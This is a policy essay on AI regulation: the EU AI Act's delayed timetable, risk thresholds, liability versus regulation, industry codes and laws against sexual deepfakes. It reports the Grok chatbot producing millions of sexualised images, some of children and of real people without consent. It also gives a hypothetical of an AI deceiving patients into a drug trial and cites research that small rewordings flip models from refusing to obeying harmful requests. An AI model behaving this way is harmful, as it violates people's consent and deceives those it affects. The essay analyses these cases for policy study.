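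Human-rights advocates object to risk-based regulation itself. Leufer and Hidvegi, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argue that the EU weakened protection by moving away from its data-protection model, which starts from people's rights. Ebers partly agrees, arguing that conduct either violates a fundamental right or does not, and that a risk calculation can hide serious harm to a few people behind a benefit to many. Gasiola and colleagues answer that courts already rank how seriously a measure interferes with a right. Courts sometimes also set a sum of money for the violation, as when an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. Ranking violations by seriousness can help regulators decide what to check first, but it does not show that the lower-ranked ones are acceptable. Data-protection law still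 applies alongside the AI Act, so people keep their rights under it whatever risk tier a system is in.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Most of the high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. The delay is sixteen months for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and a year for AI in regulated products, so the Act will not apply in full until August 2028.

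The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, cites delays in setting up national authorities and in writing technical standards, the specifications companies can follow to show they comply, as the cause. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026.

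Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the amendments to the EU AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) similarly says that the extra time does not materially reduce the work companies face. But the amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some products out of the high-risk tier. From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

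The delay will also have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that first goes on sale before the new start date can mostly stay on sale without meeting the duties until its design changes significantly. Each postponement lets more systems become established before the rules apply to them, which is the later half of the Collingridge dilemma.

### What a year of waiting is worth

This invented example illustrates when it is better to wait for evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI product is dangerous. If it is, it has a 10% chance each year of causing a harm of 1,000. A rule would cost 10 a year and prevent 60% of the harm. After one year, everyone will know whether the product is dangerous.

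The expected harm in a year is 20% × 10% × 1,000, or 20. The rule prevents 60% of that harm, or 12, and costs 10, so its net benefit is 2. If the product is known to be dangerous, the expected yearly harm is 100, and the rule's net benefit is 60 − 10, or 50. A government that applies the rule only when the danger is real gains 50 one time in five, for an average of 10.

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
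|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent law now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait a year, then legislate only if the danger is real | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Legislate now, and repeal after a year if the danger is not real | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then legislate | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The reviewed law does best because it protects people in the first year and uses the evidence in the second. Its whole advantage over the permanent law comes from the review, which has a four-in-five chance of avoiding an unnecessary cost of 10 and so is worth 8 on average. Waiting also beats the permanent law because it allows the decision to use the evidence. But if the first year brings no useful evidence, waiting has the worst result in the table.

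A year without an accident provides almost no useful evidence, because even a dangerous product has a 90% chance of causing no harm in a given year. Such a year lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 20% to about 18%. The law is still worth passing at 18%, so the government's decision doesn't change and the value of waiting stays at 2. Useful evidence would have to come from tests or from the company's own records, which the company may prefer to keep private. A disclosure duty that revealed whether the product is dangerous would raise the value of waiting from 2 to 10, so it would be worth having if its burden were below 8.

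Review clauses and disclosure duties therefore work best together, since a review needs new information and information is useful only if someone can act on it. The AI Act includes both, requiring providers to report serious incidents and the Commission to regularly review the lists of banned and high-risk uses. A reporting duty produces evidence while it is in force, but a complete ban may prevent anyone from learning whether the product was safe.

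Either policy can do worse if legislators don't act on the evidence. If nobody acts on the review, the reviewed law becomes permanent and nets 4. If a legislature that waits then responds to a confirmed danger less than 40% of the time, waiting nets less than 4, which is worse than the permanent law.

Waiting is sometimes right. The rule pays for itself in the first year only if the chance that the product is dangerous is above a certain level:

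break-even chance = yearly cost of the rule ÷ (yearly chance of harm × size of harm × share prevented)

The break-even chance here is 10 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000 × 0.6), or one in six. If the chance of danger were 10%, waiting would net 5 and the reviewed law only 1. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even chance would fall to one in sixty. A government should therefore require much less evidence before acting against a much larger harm.

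The model leaves out the money companies spend complying with a law that is later repealed, which they cannot recover and which is a reason to wait. It also leaves out users' and businesses' growing dependence on a product, which is a reason to act early. It treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain small loss, so it gives no extra weight to a catastrophe from which nobody can recover, the case in which Gunningham and Sinclair reject gradual escalation. It ignores who pays for the rule and who suffers the harm. It also assumes that the government knows the probabilities, but for many AI risks any figure would be a guess.

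### The dispute over evidence

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that lawmakers should base AI policy on scientific understanding rather than hype, and use it to speed up evidence gathering. They favour testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers. In 2024, an overlapping group suggested that governments agree in advance which policy would follow from which finding, much like the triggers in smart regulation. It also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.

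Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* against setting the standard of evidence for AI laws too high. They note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and fund much of the research, and because familiar harms that are easy to measure get more attention than new or diffuse ones. They list fifteen goals for laws that would produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

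Both papers call for governments to require or encourage more disclosure, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over rules that would restrict what companies can do. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise the danger of basing such rules on speculation, while Casper and colleagues emphasise the danger of waiting for proof that may never come. The timing example supports Bommasani and colleagues when research is likely to settle the question soon, and Casper and colleagues when companies will not disclose the evidence without a law. The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that any particular demand is insincere.

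Disclosure duties burden small firms more than large ones, and a regulator without enough staff may never read the reports. A government could also pass them as a substitute for harder decisions. But people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree to require disclosure as a way to learn more about it.

The precautionary principle goes further than either paper in allowing action without proof. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new activity. EU courts have accepted a form of the principle. In the Alpharma case, which Gasiola and colleagues cite, judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved that it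 made human infections harder to treat.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent because regulation carries risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment, so the principle would forbid both approving the drug and banning it. Ebers makes a similar point about AI when he counts the harm of using too little of it. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

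His objection has much less force against the Rio version, which does not require action and covers only cost-effective measures. The Commission's 2000 guidance was more careful still, saying that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take costs and benefits into account, remain open to review as the science develops, and be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence. These conditions come close to the reviewed law with a disclosure duty.

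### Who should set risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger, set in advance, at which a company must add safeguards or stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies pledged to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define such thresholds themselves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) compares the quantities that a threshold could use.

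A compute threshold classifies a model by the number of calculations used to train it. It is easy to apply early, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect society as a whole. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Ebers notes that models below the threshold can be just as risky. He also says that France and Germany lobbied for a level that would spare their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

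A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. This is closer to the danger, but it leaves out how likely anyone is to use the ability and what safeguards would stop them. A threshold based on the likelihood and severity of harm would cover both, but Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and can span a wide range. They recommend that companies work with outside experts and affected groups to agree on "good, not perfect" thresholds that include a margin of safety.

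Levy and Perl (2026) observe in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major AI framework states how much risk is acceptable, whereas aviation rules allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure for an AI system and the conditions in which it must work. Engineers would then test statistically whether the system meets that limit, without needing access to its inner workings.

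Dividing the work this way means that engineers do not make the value judgement, but small probabilities are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion. Levy and Perl's method needs far fewer because it adds random disturbances to an input, measures how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time, and uses the pattern to estimate how often it would fail. This works only if the measurements follow a known statistical distribution or can be converted to one, and Levy and Perl concede that this condition is not always met.

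The method also covers only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, which has a fairly well-defined job. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't, and they cite research in which small wording changes moved leading models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. A numerical threshold is therefore much more realistic for a single-purpose system than for a frontier model.

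The case for a public authority is strongest for deciding how much danger people should have to accept, because a company that sets its own limit gains from setting it high and does not bear most of the harm. Companies know more about what their systems can do, so an authority that chose a limit without their test results might pick one that was meaningless or impossible to check. A legislature could give a regulator the power to set the limit and require companies to hand over the test results it needs.

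## Seven questions for choosing between law, liability, pledges and technical fixes

A government that judges a risk serious must still decide who should control it. Safety rules are one option, but lawsuits, an industry code or a better-designed product may reduce the risk more cheaply. Economists, Australian officials and science-policy scholars have each devised tests for part of this choice. They designed the tests for accidents, telephone companies and vaccines, but most also apply to AI.

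### Safety rules or lawsuits

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, found that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for all of it, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

One advantage of liability is that a company that must pay for every harm it causes has a reason to take each precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official has to work out which precautions those are. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, expresses the company's total cost as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Society is best off when that total is as small as possible, and so is a company that pays h after every accident.

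Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under the more common negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing, so it has a reason to take that care but no reason to consider the remaining accidents when deciding how much to sell.

Both rules work poorly when a company expects to pay less than the harm it causes. Suppose a consent check costs a voice-cloning company $100,000 and removes a 10% chance of causing $5 million in fraud losses. The check is well worth installing because it prevents an expected loss of $500,000, but the company may not install it if it expects to pay less than $100,000 of that loss.

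| Situation under strict liability | Expected bill without the check | Does the company install it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim sues and recovers the full loss | $500,000 | Yes |
| Victims with a tenth of the losses sue | $50,000 | No |
| Every victim sues, but the company has only $800,000 | $80,000 | No |
| Victims with a tenth of the losses sue, and courts award ten times the loss | $500,000 | Yes |

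The last row follows a rule from Shavell for harms that often don't lead to lawsuits. If the chance of having to pay is q, courts should multiply damages by 1/q. The rule does not help in the third row, because a company cannot pay money it does not have.

The law-and-economics scholar Roee Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, sets out Shavell's reasons victims may not sue. The harm may be spread so widely that no single victim has enough at stake to sue. It may take so long to appear that the evidence is stale or the company has closed. Or victims may be unable to tell who caused it, which is common with voice cloning, where a family may never learn which software made the clone.

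A rule requiring the check would fix both failures in the table. But a regulator that knew less than the company might require a check that didn't work, and it would have to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. Courts spend money only after someone is harmed, but Shavell cites estimates that the legal process then costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell concluded in 1984 that governments had made broadly sensible choices, leaving most everyday accidents to the courts and imposing safety rules on major hazards to health or the environment.

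Sarel applied the four tests to ChatGPT in 2023 and concluded that three tend to favour liability. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, some could afford to pay for moderate harms, and an agency would struggle to police a service that can move its servers abroad. The fourth test, the chance of a lawsuit, weighed against liability, because false information can do a little harm to each of many people, and a system that keeps changing may no longer have the fault by the time a case begins.

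However, counting the tests gives them equal weight, even though failing one can be enough to make liability ineffective. For example, a developer that expects no lawsuit has little financial reason to use its superior knowledge to protect strangers.

Governments can also use rules and lawsuits together, but each can weaken the other. If following a rule protects a company from lawsuits, the company has less reason to do more than the rule requires. A regulator may also do less if it expects lawsuits to deter companies from causing harm.

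### The dispute over frontier AI

A developer's ability to pay is especially important for frontier models, because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Partly for this reason, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives tort law, under which injured people sue, an "important, albeit subsidiary" role.

American tort law already covers AI developers. If a company carelessly let a computer worm written by its model escape from a test, the owners of the damaged machines could sue. It is much less clear whether a developer would have to pay when a criminal misuses its model. American states have disagreed about a similar question, whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

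They also doubt liability for reasons other than money. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Election interference may do great damage without giving anyone an injury to sue over. Cases can take years or decades, and most end in settlements that set no precedent. The threat of liability restrains developers only to the extent that they believe their models are dangerous, so the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the risk. Under a negligence rule, a company might avoid investigating dangers for fear of creating evidence against itself.

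They still want to keep lawsuits alongside regulation. Courts can judge a new technology case by case, a company would find it harder to capture many courts than one agency, and the threat of damages can push companies to do more than a regulator requires.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil replies that the basic problem is that developers do not bear the risks they create, and that liability addresses this directly. Weil agrees that existing law cannot deter harms too large for anyone to pay for, and proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

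Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and recruits patients by deception. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the hundred patients would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for their own harm.

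Under existing doctrine, American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the victim's loss, and the multiple here is 200. The award also depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe, since a jury that chose 0.02% would award a tenth as much. Weil answers that regulators must make similar estimates when they decide how strict to be, and must do so before any system has failed.

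The $2 billion award charges the developer for the whole risk only if such a system is certain to end up in court. If only one in ten did, Shavell's multiplier would require $20 billion, which the developer may again be unable to pay. Weil concedes a similar point, that the scheme works badly if small accidents that reveal a large danger are unlikely. It would also work badly if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents did little to prevent catastrophes.

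Weil would therefore also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough or raised the money to insure itself. This would help with overconfident developers, because someone else would have to accept their estimate of the risk. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may be unable to insure such risks.

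The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with election interference and wants legislatures to set the new liability rules early, since courts may move too slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues also want statutes to clarify who is liable. They disagree with Weil over whether legislation should mainly make developers pay for risk or tell them which precautions to take. The case for required precautions is stronger for catastrophic risks, because liability works well there only if smaller accidents come first and courts recognise what those accidents reveal.

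### Australian tests for industry codes

Shavell's four tests do not cover industry codes. Australian officials have had to judge when such codes are good enough, because Australia's broadcasting and telecoms laws rely on them. *Factors in determining regulatory form*, by the Australian Law Reform Commission, summarises the general advice in the government's Best Practice Regulation Handbook, which is to consider direct regulation when, among other things, a problem is high-risk, the community needs the certainty of legal sanctions, and there is a history of repeated or flagrant breaches that nobody can effectively punish. Self-regulation may suit low-risk problems that the market can fix and that raise no major health or safety concerns.

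The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates both industries, published a more detailed list in *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015). Seven of the twelve conditions concern the industry and five concern the scheme.

- **Industry:** a few firms cover most of the market; competition is strong; products are easy to compare; firms share an interest in solving the problem; firms gain by complying; the possible harm to consumers is modest; and the market changes too quickly for fixed rules.
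- **Scheme:** objectives are clear; the regulator has the necessary skills and powers; sanctions are credible; consumers help to shape the rules; and the public knows that the scheme exists.

Some of these conditions conflict. A few large firms can agree on a code more easily than many small ones, but they may compete less. Frontier AI meets the conditions about few firms and rapid change, but its possible harms are far from modest. ACMA does not weight the conditions, and advises reconsidering a code only if very few of them hold. It is firmer about incentives, and warns against relying on an industry whose interests differ substantially from the public's unless there is outside pressure.

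ACMA's experience with telecoms shows how hard it can be to move away from a code. Since 2008, the industry-written Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code had covered areas including sales, billing and debt. The scheme had several of the features on ACMA's list, including a trade association and a regulator that could enforce the code. In 2015, ACMA was looking for rules that it could hand back to industry.

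Over the following decade the regulator moved the other way, taking the rules on complaint handling, financial hardship and customers facing domestic violence out of the code and putting them into standards that it enforces directly. The industry began revising the rest of the code in May 2023. ACMA (2025) judged the revised code a marked improvement but refused to register it because it offered too little protection on irresponsible selling, credit checks, disconnection and information about mobile coverage. The regulator gave the industry 30 days, the legal minimum, to fix the existing code.

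In March 2026, ACMA (2026) announced that it would replace the code with its own standard. It argued that Australians now depended more on their phones, and that network outages, failed emergency calls and poor selling practices had damaged confidence in the industry. A standard would also give the regulator stronger powers that it could use sooner. According to iTnews' *ACMA to set safeguards for telco consumers directly*, the trade association defended the industry's record but promised to cooperate, while the main consumer group welcomed the decision.

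Nearly three years had passed since the revision began, and the 2019 code was to remain in force until the new standard started. The law caused part of the delay, because it requires ACMA to give the industry a chance to write a code first. Derek Wilding, in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), notes that a government paper had proposed moving these protections to the regulator six years earlier. Wilding also describes how ACMA rejected a new code for commercial television in June 2025 while the old one stayed in force, and suggests that the system lacks a next step. A trigger of the kind Gunningham and Sinclair recommend would supply one. For example, the regulator could write the rules itself if it had not approved a code by a set date.

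The telecoms case shows that an outdated code can last for years while an industry and its regulator negotiate a new one, but it provides little evidence of how much harm the code prevented. Stronger powers matter only if the regulator uses them. ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026) records that the provider Skymesh received a formal warning for breaking record-keeping rules 20 times over more than two years.

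### When a technical fix is enough

Some problems need neither a code nor a law because technology solves them. In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for recognising such problems, which ASU News describes in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. They compared vaccines, which have greatly reduced disease, with methods of teaching children to read, none of which has proved clearly better than the rest over a century.

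Their first rule is that the technology must itself contain most of the solution. A vaccine works reliably even in a badly run health system, whereas a reading method depends on teachers, training and schools. The second is that people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute, and this helps doctors, schools and insurers work together. The third is that research is most likely to help when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

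A consent check for voice cloning passes some of these tests. Engineers can improve existing checks, and testers can count how many unauthorised clones get through. The scams prevented are harder to count, because victims often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned. One company's check is also only a partial solution, because it does not protect a family from a clone made with a competitor's software. A vaccine, by contrast, protects the person who receives it even if other people refuse it.

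Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) treat the rules as a way to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing policy. This limit is sensible because the rules help identify which problems technology can solve, but not whether a company will pay to install it.

### The seven questions

Seven questions follow from these tests and the theories of escalation and proportionality. Some of the questions overlap with tests for AI legislation that the British and Australian governments have published.

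| Question | What it asks | Main sources | Answer that favours legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the harm, and can anyone reverse it? | The Australian handbook; ACMA; Gunningham and Sinclair | Grave or irreversible |
| Incentive | Does whoever must apply the fix gain from it? | ACMA; Clarke; Weil | No |
| Coverage | Do the participants cause most of the harm? | ACMA; Clarke | No |
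| Verification | Can outsiders check that the fix or promise works? | Sarewitz and Nelson; Shavell | Only if the law gives them access |
| Record | What has the milder measure achieved? | The Australian handbook; Ayres and Braithwaite | Little, after a fair trial |
| Legal gap | Do existing laws reach the harm in practice? | Shavell; NAIAC | No |
| Workable rule | Can a legislature write a rule that regulators can enforce and courts will uphold? | Shavell; the proportionality test | Yes |

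**Severity** determines how long a government can safely try milder measures, because a bank can sometimes refund stolen money but nobody can reverse a death.

A company's **incentive** to fix a problem depends on who benefits from the fix. A company whose customers complain about errors has a reason to fix them without a law. A voice-cloning company has much less reason to install a consent check, because the check mostly protects people who aren't its customers.

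**Coverage** limits how much a pledge can reduce total harm. If the companies that sign it cause 40% of the harm and cut their share by 90%, the total falls by 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Even if they eliminated their share, the total would fall by only 40%. If a third of the harm prevented by the 90% cut then moved to companies that had not signed, the total would fall by only 24%. A statute can have the same weakness if some of the harm comes from companies abroad that it cannot reach.

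**Verification** is easy when anyone can buy the product and test it, as Consumer Reports did with voice cloning. It is much harder when the important tests take place inside a company before release, unless a law requires the company to disclose the results.

A measure's **record** should be judged by whether the harm has changed, because joining a scheme can be poor evidence of good conduct, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme suggests. A new measure has no record, which is different from having a bad one, and it may deserve time if the harm is mild.

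A **legal gap** can exist in practice even when a law covers the harm on paper. The law may fail because victims cannot identify the person responsible, or because that person cannot pay. If the only problem is that nobody enforces the law, a larger enforcement budget may help more than a new statute.

The lack of a **workable rule** is the most common reason to wait or to pass a narrower law. For example, a legislature may be unable to define a dangerous model precisely but still able to require companies to report accidents.

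A government should not simply count how many answers favour a law. The questions about incentive, coverage and verification help predict whether a milder measure can work, and the record shows whether it did. Even if all four answers favour a law, a new statute may add nothing if existing law already covers the harm, or do damage if nobody can write a sensible rule. Two governments could also agree on every answer but choose differently because one would rather risk acting too late and the other too early.

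For voice cloning, the answers favour a narrow law. The harm is serious, though victims can sometimes recover their money. Toolmakers have little incentive to prevent it, and their legal duties are unclear. A rule requiring a reliable consent check looks workable because an inspector could test the check from outside the company. The rule's main weakness would be that it would not bind services abroad.

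## Sexual deepfakes

Several governments have passed narrow laws against sexual deepfakes, similar to the laws that voice cloning seems to call for. Sexual deepfakes show real people naked or in sexual acts, nearly always without their consent. Engineers and platforms had milder measures in place before most of these laws passed, and researchers have begun to measure what happened afterwards.

### The harm and its scale

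Most victims of sexual deepfakes are women. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) summarises research in which victims describe extortion, stalking and humiliation in front of people they know, often because the images circulate with identifying information. Most of this harm can occur even if nobody believes the image is real. Deleting the image does not undo the damage, since strangers may have saved copies.

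Nobody has a full count of victims. Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% reported being targeted with deepfake pornography. The survey predates the image editors of 2025 and 2026, so the share is probably higher now.

Sexual deepfakes often target people who are not famous. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others for sexual material. They judged that 86.1% asked for a deepfake, mostly of private people whom the posters described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

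### Filters, hashes and pledges

The best-known image generators refuse requests to undress real people, but their filters only protect against users of those products. Anyone can download an open model and run it without a filter, and researchers have found that sharing sites host many models trained to depict particular individuals.

Platforms also ban these images in their own rules, but enforcement has been poor. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes an audit of the social network X by Qiwei and colleagues, who posted AI-made nude images and then reported them. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations, but over three weeks it removed none of those reported as non-consensual. American copyright law exposes a platform to lawsuits if it ignores a valid notice, but in 2024 no federal law did the same for intimate images.

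A better-designed fix is StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL launched with Meta in 2021. It lets a victim block an image without showing it to anyone, using a short code, called a hash, that software calculates from the file.

1. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device reduces the picture to its broad pattern of light and dark and turns the pattern into a code. One common method produces 256 ones and zeros.
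3. Only the code goes to StopNCII. The picture stays on the device, and nobody can rebuild it from the code.
4. Participating platforms calculate the same kind of code for pictures that users post, and look for matches.

Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 digits. A resized or lightly edited copy differs in only a few, so a platform can treat a difference of 31 digits or fewer as a match and check the picture against its rules.

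The method works well against copies of a known image on a participating platform. It cannot help a victim who has no copy of the image. It also fails against a new fake of the same person, because the new image has a different code, and AI has made new fakes easy to make.

In September 2024 the White House announced voluntary commitments from several companies and organizations. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to use testing to guard against their models producing sexual abuse imagery, and to remove nude images from training data where they thought it appropriate. They and Common Crawl, which supplies much of the text and links that AI developers train on, also promised to source data responsibly. The payment services Cash App and Square promised to curb payments to companies that make or publish sexual abuse imagery. The payment promise was unusual because it could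 hurt businesses that had made no commitments themselves.

The main problem was "nudify" services, which exist to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Gibson and colleagues studied 20 popular nudify websites and found that many targeted women specifically. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. None of these companies had any reason to sign a pledge, because filtering out fake nudes would end their business. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not sign either.

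### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has built it into X, which Musk also controls. Users can call on Grok in a public thread, and its answer appears there for everyone to see. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. According to The Independent, it would remove clothes, put people in bikinis and place them in sexual positions. Musk joined in at first, reposting images of himself and others in bikinis, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* records.

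The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced the most detailed estimate of the scale. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in about eleven days. AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the 4.6 million images showed children, which corresponds to roughly 100 in the sample.

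Random sampling adds little error to the larger figure, perhaps 30,000 images either way, but about a fifth either way to the figure for images of children. The CCDH's definition is a much larger source of uncertainty, because it includes any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear and does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. The New York Times counted only images of women over nine days and reached at least 1.8 million. Two to three million sexualised images is therefore a fair estimate, but the number that showed a real person without consent is smaller and unknown.

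X responded on 9 January by limiting the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X also said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. That protection therefore depended on each country's law. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people after the restrictions on X took effect.

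Fontana and colleagues tested how well the restrictions worked. They collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and analysed the 50,041 with a Grok-made image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, about 3% of those analysed, a user had asked for intimate imagery and Grok had supplied it. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so some of those may have been consensual.

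This 3% is not comparable with the CCDH's 65%, because Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request as well as a sexual result. They also have no data from before the restrictions, so their figures cannot show how far the abuse fell. But abuse still occurred once every few dozen images a month after X said it had dealt with the problem. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and X could have suspended their accounts without new technology or a new law.

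Governments responded faster than usual. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. On 12 January the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and two weeks later the European Commission opened another. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms.

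Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that safeguards were deliberately left out for speed, edginess and market value. This is a critic's interpretation of the motive, but the risk reports and the reported staffing are consistent with it.

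### The laws

Legislatures can punish the person who shares an image, the person who makes it, the platform that hosts it or the company that supplies the tool. The table compares the first three, and the rules on tools come after it.

| | Sharing | Making, without sharing | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | A crime since May 2025 | Not a crime if the image shows an adult | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request, since May 2026 |
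| England and Wales | A crime since January 2024 | A crime since February 2026 | Duties to assess risks and remove illegal content, since March 2025 |
| European Union | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | Left to member states | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks |
| South Korea | A crime, with up to seven years in prison | The same crime and the same maximum | Removal after a report |

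#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The American law, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery". A forgery counts only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real picture, so the law does not cover crude drawings or obvious cartoons.

If the victim is an adult, a prosecutor must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern, that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially what it shows, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

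The platform duties began a year later, on 19 May 2026. A victim sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that this duty covers websites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content, and that each violation can cost $53,088. The FTC enforces the duty, and victims cannot sue a platform under the Act. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to file a complaint once the 48 hours have passed.

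The Act does not ban nudify tools. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer them, saying the companies appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal of images on their platforms. A nudify service that hosted no images would be harder to pursue on these grounds.

#### Britain, the EU and South Korea

Britain added its offences one at a time. Sharing a sexual deepfake became a crime in England and Wales in January 2024. A 2025 statute made it a crime to create one or ask someone else to, but that offence was not yet in force when the Grok images appeared. Ministers then hurried to bring it into force, which happened in February 2026. The government had also announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools, and it chose to do so through its Crime and Policing Bill.

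Ofcom regulates platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to cut off a site's payments or block access to it. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user in private.

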